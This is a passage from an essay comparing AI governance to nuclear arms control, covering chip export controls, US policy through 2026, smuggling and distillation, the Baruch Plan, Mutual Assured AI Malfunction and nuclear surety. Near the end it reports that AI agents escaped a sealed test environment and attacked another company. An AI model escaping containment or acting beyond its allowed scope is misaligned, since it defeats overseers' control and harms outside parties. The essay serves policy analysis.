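The general principles of a nuclear bomb have been public since 1945, when the US government published an account of its wartime project. Fissile material is harder to get. Uranium ore is fairly common, but less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, and raising that share to bomb grade takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and extracting it takes another specialised plant. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore concentrate on the material and the equipment that makes it.

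Compute governance applies the same idea to AI. A developer needs algorithms, data and compute to make a model. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but compute comes from physical chips that very few companies can make. A government that controls who gets the chips may be able to influence who trains frontier models, without finding or counting the models.

### Chips, uranium and centrifuges

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the fullest case for this approach. They give four reasons compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, regulators can count chips and the operations they perform, and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain.

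That chain is narrowest at three companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips but relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make them. TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips in 2024, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. Nuclear equipment has more suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, restricts a list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and Sastry and colleagues note that each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips should be easier to control in this respect.

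In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare AI development to uranium processing. Mines and mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment turns the yellowcake into fuel for power stations or material for bombs. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces models of varying capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, outsiders can potentially monitor them, and the product can be useful or dangerous.

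They add that the parallel is inexact, because training does not use up the chips. A chip processing data is more like a centrifuge enriching uranium, a data centre is more like an enrichment plant, and the model is the counterpart of the enriched uranium. This weakens the case for treating chips like bomb material. A kilogram of uranium can go into only one bomb, but a chip can help train one model after another for years, and the owner can copy each model at almost no cost. The history of centrifuges is also less reassuring than that of fissile material. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

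Sastry and colleagues concede several other limits. Chips are harder to detect at a border than bomb material because they are not radioactive. Some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what the best-known general models of the time needed. Running a finished model also takes much less hardware than training it.

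Publishing model weights has no close nuclear counterpart. A bomb design is of little use without fissile material, but anyone who downloads a model gets the benefit of all the compute used to train it. Sastry and colleagues also worry that controls could concentrate power over computing in governments, and would exclude small-scale computing from them.

### O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace"

O'Keefe, who co-wrote that paper, proposed an international agreement based on control of the chips. Its members, led by the United States and its allies, would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop countries outside the agreement from undercutting it. They would rely partly on export controls on chips and cloud computing to prevent this undercutting. A member that broke the rules could lose access to both chips and cloud computing.

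O'Keefe calls the comparison with highly enriched uranium imperfect, chiefly because AI chips have many more harmless uses. Denying a country chips is therefore a much harsher penalty than denying it highly enriched uranium. A country can still have nuclear electricity without highly enriched uranium, but without advanced chips it may lose medical, scientific and commercial uses of AI along with the dangerous ones.

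The benefits therefore have to be generous enough to attract members, but O'Keefe warns that a country might take chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. O'Keefe also suggests subsidising access to models running elsewhere. This would reduce the risk because the provider could cut off access, but it would also make the recipient dependent on the provider, which many governments would dislike.

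O'Keefe doubts that governments could simply copy nuclear inspections, and says nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost. The plan works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government building frontier AI for its own armed forces would be harder to restrain.

### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

US policy resembles only part of this plan. The US denies advanced chips to rivals, but China could not regain access by adopting AI safety rules.

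The United States introduced the controls on China in October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out, and most others could buy only limited quantities without special permission. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models. Like the NPT, it gave countries different rights, but it was an American regulation that the other countries had not agreed to.

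The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Its policy on sales to China also changed several times. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a less powerful chip, and in July it let sales resume. According to Sims in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product.

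By January 2026 President Trump had also approved sales of the more powerful H200 to China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government, as SiliconANGLE reported. The administration evidently saw the H200 as a valuable export with some security risk, and would be unlikely to approve sales of highly enriched uranium on the same terms. The Chinese government then restricted purchases, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping the chip to China, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

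On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give companies based in China, or certain other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already give such companies more than that amount have 90 days to get a licence.

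The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there may end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in America are exempt if they file monthly reports. Shipments to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The same rule formally rescinded the Biden scheme.

Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill extending export controls to remote access. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) lists several Senate proposals that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

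### How many chips a training run needs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, but achieves only 40% of that in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000

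A purchase of that size is hard to hide, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a little under a threefold improvement each year, though the estimate has wide uncertainty and the present rate may be different. If the improvement were exactly threefold a year, the compute the developer needs would fall as follows.

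| Years later | Operations for the same performance | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 |

The table assumes that the chips stay the same. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further.

The November rule sets its limit at the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 90 days, 750 of the chips in this example could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or just over 2% of the original run. On these assumptions, a developer renting just under the limit could match the original model after about three and a half years. To prevent this, the government would have to keep lowering the limit, which would catch more and more ordinary users.

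Nuclear material differs from chips because a bomb needs a minimum amount of it. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs a mass of about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction. Bomb designers can reduce this by compressing the metal or surrounding it with a material that reflects neutrons, but only so far. For decades the IAEA has used 25 kg of uranium-235 as its significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. Waiting can't make up for a shortage of uranium, whereas half as many chips can do the same training run in twice the time.

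Sastry and colleagues point out that more efficient methods also help the leading developers. Each year it takes less compute to reach a given level of capability, but the most capable models have tended to need more, because their developers combine better methods with more chips. Controls on chips might therefore keep a country from leading while doing little to stop it from reaching the previous year's level. Whether that is enough depends on what the previous year's models can do.

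### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, diverted some of them to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified under oath at a closed hearing on 1 December 2026. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks told reporters that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, but had not specifically said they were Nvidia's. Meeks also said that Huang had previously denied that such diversion was happening.

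Chinese companies may have made extensive use of AI chips that the United States does not allow China to buy. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are covered by the ban.

People smuggle nuclear material and equipment too, so chip smuggling does not by itself undermine the comparison. But chip controls can still work when much more gets through. If 25 kg of highly enriched uranium reaches a country that wants a bomb, the controls may have failed completely. A buyer who gets 3,000 smuggled chips has less than a tenth of what the training run in the example requires. The controls have still slowed that buyer down, since it must train a smaller model or take much longer.

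Renting chips abroad is legal in many cases and may be more important. A company in Shanghai can send code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh. Countries also pay foreign plants to enrich uranium, but the uranium has to be physically carried across the border. Customs checks are useless for a model sent over the internet, so the regulator has to ask data centres who their customers are. One advantage of renting for the regulator is that a data centre can cut off a customer, while Nvidia cannot easily recall a chip it has sold.

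A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This still requires chips, but it avoids some of the expensive work that went into the stronger model. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

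How much this helped them is disputed. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Either way, the comparison with uranium is weakest here, because developers can improve a model by querying someone else's, and uranium enrichment has no equivalent. Chip controls do not stop those queries, so American companies would have to detect and block the accounts responsible.

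By December 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that it trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Nuclear controls that left a country three months from a bomb would not be considered very successful. But the estimate does not show how large the gap would have been without the chip controls, and it excludes the stronger models that American companies have not released. The gap also depends on the task, and in October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

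In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, made by Amazon, also trailed by about six months, although Amazon can buy all the advanced chips it can afford. Something other than export controls must explain that delay, such as how much Amazon chose to spend on the model. The size of a gap therefore does not prove that chips are unimportant or that the controls work.

### Amodei's North Korea comparison and Nvidia's answer

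Supporters of selling AI chips abroad often argue that the sales keep other countries dependent on American technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that selling chips to China on these grounds was "like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He repeated the comparison that month at Davos and called the sale of H200 chips to China "crazy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

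Amodei compares chips to the finished weapon, which goes well beyond Sastry and colleagues' comparison to the equipment for making bomb material. His essay also contains a better argument that doesn't rely on the North Korea comparison. He argues that chips and the tools for making them are the main bottleneck to powerful AI, that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will probably arrive within those years. Selling chips now would therefore help China when it mattered most. Each premise is disputable, but they are about AI, and evidence can count for or against them.

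In an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put Amodei's remark to Huang, who called the comparison "lunacy". When Patel suggested enriched uranium instead, Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and later explained that "it's a chip that they can make themselves". He argued that China could make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them, since it had plenty of electricity to run them, and that its researchers were very good at finding efficient algorithms. He said export controls would only push Chinese developers towards Chinese hardware, which might then spread to other countries along with their models.

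Patel replied that Chinese AI companies themselves complained of a compute shortage, and that Huawei's 910C chip had only a third to a half of the H200's performance. He also doubted China could manufacture enough chips to make up the difference. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, likewise thinks China's capacity to make even much worse chips is severely limited. Huang conceded that Chinese customers wanted Nvidia's chips because they were better, and that selling them would give China compute, but he thought the benefits to the American industry outweighed this.

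China's own restrictions on the H200 are a problem for both men's arguments. If the chips were as decisive as Amodei's comparison suggests, China would be unlikely to turn them away. The restrictions also count against Huang's view that sales can keep China dependent on American technology, because Beijing seems determined to avoid that dependence even when Washington allows the sales.

Both also have commercial interests. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Their positions are closer than their language suggests. Huang wants the United States to have the best chips first and told Congress in December that sales should have national security limits, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Much of their practical disagreement is about whether China should be able to buy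 chips a generation or two behind the best.

### Is the value of AI gradual?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the comparison altogether in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium, because smugglers already get chips past the controls and Chinese companies can eventually learn to make them. They also argue that the advantage of nuclear weapons comes mostly from having one at all, since even the oldest and crudest transforms a country's position. They instead compare AI to electricity or the combustion engine, whose value grows as the technology improves.

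This is broadly right about the bomb, but exaggerated. A country with one bomb and no reliable missile is much less secure than one whose arsenal could survive a surprise attack. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads between them, which would have been pointless if only the first one counted.

AI can also have thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from public release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. The company said it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system. A model that cannot find a particular flaw is useless for exploiting it, so a modest improvement in general ability may suddenly change what an attacker can do. The number of chips still matters after that point, since, as Patel observed, a million copies of an AI hacker would be much more dangerous than a thousand.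 And while a bomb built in 1945 could still destroy a city, an AI hacker's advantage fades as defenders repair the flaws.

Horowitz and Kahn allow for one exception, that a future superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, though they consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept. Amodei worries about this possibility because he thinks AI could help design its own successors and let the leader pull away from everyone else. If he is right, a few years' delay at the critical time could be decisive. They therefore disagree mainly about where AI is heading, which the present state of the chip trade cannot settle.

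Controls on chips could still be worthwhile even if Horowitz and Kahn are right that the value of AI increases gradually. Patel's argument doesn't depend on a threshold, because any extra compute lets a country train a better model or run more copies of it. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up, and ask what it should do with that time. Sastry and colleagues would use it to prepare defences against capabilities that will eventually spread. Anthropic did this on a small scale with Mythos by giving other companies early access so they could fix their software.

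## The Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan and deterrence

Export controls can give a country a lead in AI, but the country must still decide what to do with it. The United States faced a similar decision between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. It kept building bombs, offered to hand nuclear technology over to an international authority, and came to depend on deterrence after the first Soviet test. People now cite this history to argue for a government-led race to powerful AI, for international control of AI, or for a system of mutual threats. These policies conflict, so comparing AI to the bomb cannot by itself justify any of them.

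### A Manhattan Project for AI

The first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission advises Congress, and its 12 members approved the report unanimously. Under the recommendation, Congress would let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before all others.

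Energy Secretary Chris Wright took up the comparison in February 2025 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime project had enriched uranium. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Wright said, as quoted in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). He was attending an event where more than 1,000 government scientists tried out AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic took part, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* reported that Wright's department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI.

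The original Manhattan Project had one customer, the US Army, which controlled the factories and the product. Its one goal was a working bomb, and the test in New Mexico in July 1945 proved that the scientists had built one. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to Rigzone's *We're at the Start of a New Manhattan Project*. That is roughly $40 billion in today's money.

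AI companies do not lack money on that scale. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, assumes that four American technology companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. Even the lower figure is about a hundred times the cost of the wartime project. A government programme could instead supply direction, but AI companies compete with one another and have millions of customers who want different things. AGI also has no equivalent of the New Mexico test. In one sentence, the commission defines it both as AI that is at least as good as humans in every area of thought and as AI that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme might meet the lower standard years before the higher one, and its managers could disagree during those years about whether they had finished.

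Secrecy would also be harder to maintain for AI. The wartime scientists worked in isolation imposed by the state, whereas recent AI advances owe a good deal to openly published models, as the Modern War Institute at West Point points out. Even that isolation did not keep the bomb secret. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy.

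The commission's two measures need none of these features. Long contracts and priority orders are familiar tools of defence procurement, and they would leave private companies in charge of the technology. A commentary from the legal-affairs outlet CAFE makes a similar complaint about the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up science with AI. The wartime government owned the bomb it paid for and was fighting a war that Congress had declared, while Genesis relies on private partners under commercial terms the government has not yet settled. In both cases, the comparison with the Manhattan Project conveys urgency much more than it describes how the plan would work.

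That urgency came from the fear of a German bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 after being told that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans did not know this, and they kept going even after Germany surrendered. Their success led Stalin to speed up the Soviet project.

China is a real competitor in AI, whereas Germany turned out not to be one in nuclear weapons. However, a crash programme makes most sense if the Chinese government is running one too. The introduction to the commission's report lists AI with chips, aviation, batteries and robotics as industries that China subsidises in the hope of dominating them. That is an industrial policy that falls short of a sprint to AGI. If American officials mistake it for a sprint, their own programme could give Beijing a reason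 to start one. Wright's power stations are easier to justify, because data centres need electricity regardless of who is racing.

### The Baruch Plan and why it failed

The physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race in 1944, a year before the first test. In January 1946 the US government asked a committee to work out how the world might prevent such a race. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the work. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, was the leading scientist among their advisers.

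The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 rejected a system of national nuclear industries with inspectors, because inspectors would have had to work out the intentions behind mines and plants that were legal in themselves. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving only safer work to individual countries. Any enrichment plant outside the authority would be illegal whatever its purpose, so cheating would be easier to recognise. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. A government that seized the ones on its territory would still need time to make bombs, and other countries would have plants too. The United States would give up its weapons in stages as the controls came into force.

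President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original scheme relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted definite penalties for violators that no country could veto. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out the controls afterwards.

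The order of steps in each plan would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, argue that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. The American and Soviet governments expected different things from an agreement, their interests clashed around the world, and distrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, Truman's administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. If this is right, the plan would have failed even without Baruch's changes.

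Zaidi and Dafoe draw cautious lessons for AI. When people fear a technology enough, a government can adopt plans that would normally look naive, and officials who think mainly about national power may support them, sometimes cynically. Secrecy and muddled policymaking can undermine that support, and a country that offers to cooperate takes risks. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this was a single episode, and that one large shock might have changed how it ended. They recommend learning from how the officials behaved and giving less weight to the outcome. The Baruch Plan therefore does little to show that international control of AI is impossible, though it is quite good evidence that governments will fight over who disarms first.

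They also point out that AI already matters to the economy, whereas in 1946 the economic value of nuclear energy was unclear. Governments today would be giving up control of something they and their voters use.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The history is consistent with that, since governments rejected the Atomic Development Authority and created the much weaker IAEA in 1957. But by then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb, and the partial measures that followed mostly restrained countries that did not. Partial measures for AI could likewise fail to restrain the leading developers, who worry people most.

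The idea of an international monopoly still has supporters. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* favors an "International Monopoly" after finding fault with the alternatives. It argues that there may be no technical way to verify limits on advanced AI, and that there is no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute.

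In an AI monopoly, large data centres would take the place of uranium plants, but the protection against seizure would be much weaker. A government that seized an enrichment plant in 1950 would still have had to enrich the uranium and build the bombs, and Acheson and Lilienthal could rely on that delay to give others time to respond. A government that seized a data centre today might be able to run the world's most capable model within hours. The authority could encrypt the weights and divide the keys among several countries, but it would then be relying on computer security.

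### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival that seems about to build superintelligence, and want to turn those threats into a stable system.

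Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons that might even defeat nuclear deterrence, and that no rival could rely on its promises not to use them. The state could also lose control of the AI, which would threaten its allies too. They argue that other states would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project, and that they currently have the means because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.

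A state would start by spying on the rival's project. It could then secretly degrade training runs, move on to open cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell each other about these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals verify what happens inside them.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates a prediction from a recommendation. The prediction is that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because China would threaten or carry out sabotage and Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is that the two countries advance slowly together under that threat. Someone might expect Chinese sabotage but doubt that Washington would back down, in which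 case the threats would lead towards war.

The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, but the two work differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Act to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
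| What the other side must detect | Missiles and explosions | Progress inside a company or laboratory |
| What it must keep | Enough weapons to strike back | Ways to sabotage the project |
| Cost to the offender | Its cities | Its AI project, and more if the conflict escalates |

Critics have disputed most of the right-hand column. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that MAD has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that MAIM has none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that one red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

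The reply is reasonable about ambiguity but less convincing about recursion. A company could let AI do half its research, then 90%, then 99%, without any event that outsiders would notice. In 1949, American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet test. Even with this evidence, some senior American officials did not want to believe that their monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute doubts that anything comparable will reveal the first superintelligence.

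In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that deterrence needs a clear red line, a credible threat and sufficiently severe consequences. He argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) falls short, partly because recursive AI self-improvement might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that better monitoring would let states set earlier red lines. But the monitoring has to be in place before the recursion begins, and governments have to agree to it while they still suspect each other of racing.

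The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, question whether the threat costs enough. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage also loses the project, so it might as well try. A simple calculation shows the force of this. Let V be the value a government puts on success, C the cost of the project, p the chance that rivals stop it, and D any further damage they do. Then:

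expected gain from racing = (1 − p) × V − C − p × D

Suppose V is 20 times C and D is zero. Racing is then worthwhile on average unless rivals have more than a 95% chance of stopping the project. To stop it, they must detect it soon enough and then sabotage it successfully. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance of both is only 64%. If D is instead 1,000 times C, as it might be if the penalty were nuclear war, even a 2% chance of being stopped makes racing a loss on average. MAD can therefore work under much more uncertainty than MAIM can, because its penalty is so large.

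Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful even if it does not deter a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which raises C and slows its research, and the prospect of further escalation raises D. That prospect strengthens the threat, but by making a wider war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but acknowledges that it threatens military escalation and predicts that it would slow progress on AI rather than stop it permanently.

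The scheme also requires states to leave their AI projects somewhat vulnerable. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, states could only use missiles against rival projects, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. This has a Cold War precedent in the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences so that each would remain open to retaliation. But unlike missile defences, which only stop missiles, the security measures that keep out Chinese saboteurs also keep out criminals who want to steal a model.

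Hendrycks and Khoja find many comparisons with MAD unhelpful, because MAIM relies on acting first. It needs no surviving arsenal, and the attacker need not be identifiable. They liken it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is closer but not very reassuring, because sabotage delayed Iran without persuading it to stop. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed its enrichment sites.

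Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States was much more careful with larger powers. It did not attack the Soviet bomb project while it alone had nuclear weapons, and in 1964 President Johnson's advisers considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that superintelligence would threaten a rival's survival more than a first Chinese bomb did. The case for MAIM then depends on how powerful superintelligence would be, and nuclear history provides little evidence about that.

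### Ferguson's call for arms control

Ferguson draws on the same four years of American nuclear monopoly to argue for a treaty. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos, and China had nothing equal to it. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping might fear an American cyberattack and act first, perhaps by asserting control over shipping to Taiwan to gain control of TSMC. To avoid this, he argues, the United States and China should create a non-proliferation regime for models at the level of Mythos, similar to the one for nuclear weapons. He also wants AI companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

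Ferguson calls the nuclear analogy imperfect, and the difficulty is timing. By Ferguson's account, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States, yet Ferguson expects China to negotiate because it is behind and vulnerable. China may do so, but the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable when it refused the Baruch Plan in 1946. China might prefer to catch up first, especially if it expects to do so within a year or two.

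Ferguson notes that Anthropic estimated others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. A bomb programme, by contrast, takes years and specialised plants, so the nuclear powers had time to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty before many other states had the bomb. A treaty that covered only models like Mythos could be out of date before anyone ratified it. Negotiators would need a rule that also covers later models, or one that limits compute.

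Ferguson's proposal for the companies depends less on China. A company can keep a model off the public market whether or not China signs an agreement, although it will worry about losing customers to companies that release theirs.

### Command authority and surety

Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, loosely compares the heads of AI companies to the US president, who alone can order the use of the country's nuclear weapons. One person at a company may decide to release a model that others could use to harm millions. The president, however, faces elections and impeachment, the cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. Company heads answer mainly to investors. Gibbons concludes that oversight has to apply to every developer, because goodwill is not enough.

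The comparison supports this conclusion more strongly than Gibbons claims. Presidents have sole authority to launch nuclear weapons largely because a missile can arrive in about half an hour, which leaves no time for a committee. Companies face no such deadline for releasing a model, and a regulator could spend weeks reviewing it, so the usual justification for trusting one person does not apply.

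Gibbons also compares AI with "surety", the US standard that nuclear weapons must be safe, secure and under positive control, meaning they should not go off by accident, fall into the wrong hands or work without a proper order. Armed guards protect the weapons, at least two people must be present when anyone handles one, and many cannot be armed without a code. Since 1968, American designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.

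AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has some control over them and can close a customer's account, but it cannot know what most customers intend and has to let nearly all of them in. If a model receives a billion requests a day, one in 100,000 is seriously dangerous, and safeguards stop 99.9% of those, ten dangerous requests still succeed every day. No standard of nuclear surety would allow an army to lose control of ten warheads a day, though most harmful answers from a model do far less damage than a warhead. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control altogether.

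The standard may be impossible to meet even before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Gibbons takes this as a sign that surety is much harder for AI than for warheads, which do not try to escape. Gibbons proposes stricter test environments, delays before the public gets more capable models, and strict limits on AI that improves itself.

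Gibbons argues that if advanced models are an existential threat, they should be held to the same surety standards as nuclear weapons. The argument is strong for such a model, and it would rule out ordinary commercial release. It does not apply to a model whose worst likely use is fraud. Companies could still apply part of the standard to their most capable unreleased models by restricting access to the weights and requiring two people to approve any transfer. These precautions would also make sabotage harder, so a government that wanted both surety and MAIM, which depends on sabotage being possible, would have to decide how well protected its AI companies should be.

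## Licensing AI models like nuclear reactors

Governments own nuclear weapons and can lock them away. An American power reactor is more like an AI model in that a company usually owns it, earns money only by running it, and could harm many outsiders if something goes wrong. The company needs a licence from a nuclear regulator before it can start the reactor. Since 2023 politicians and heads of AI companies have proposed a similar licence for frontier models.

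### How a reactor gets permission to run

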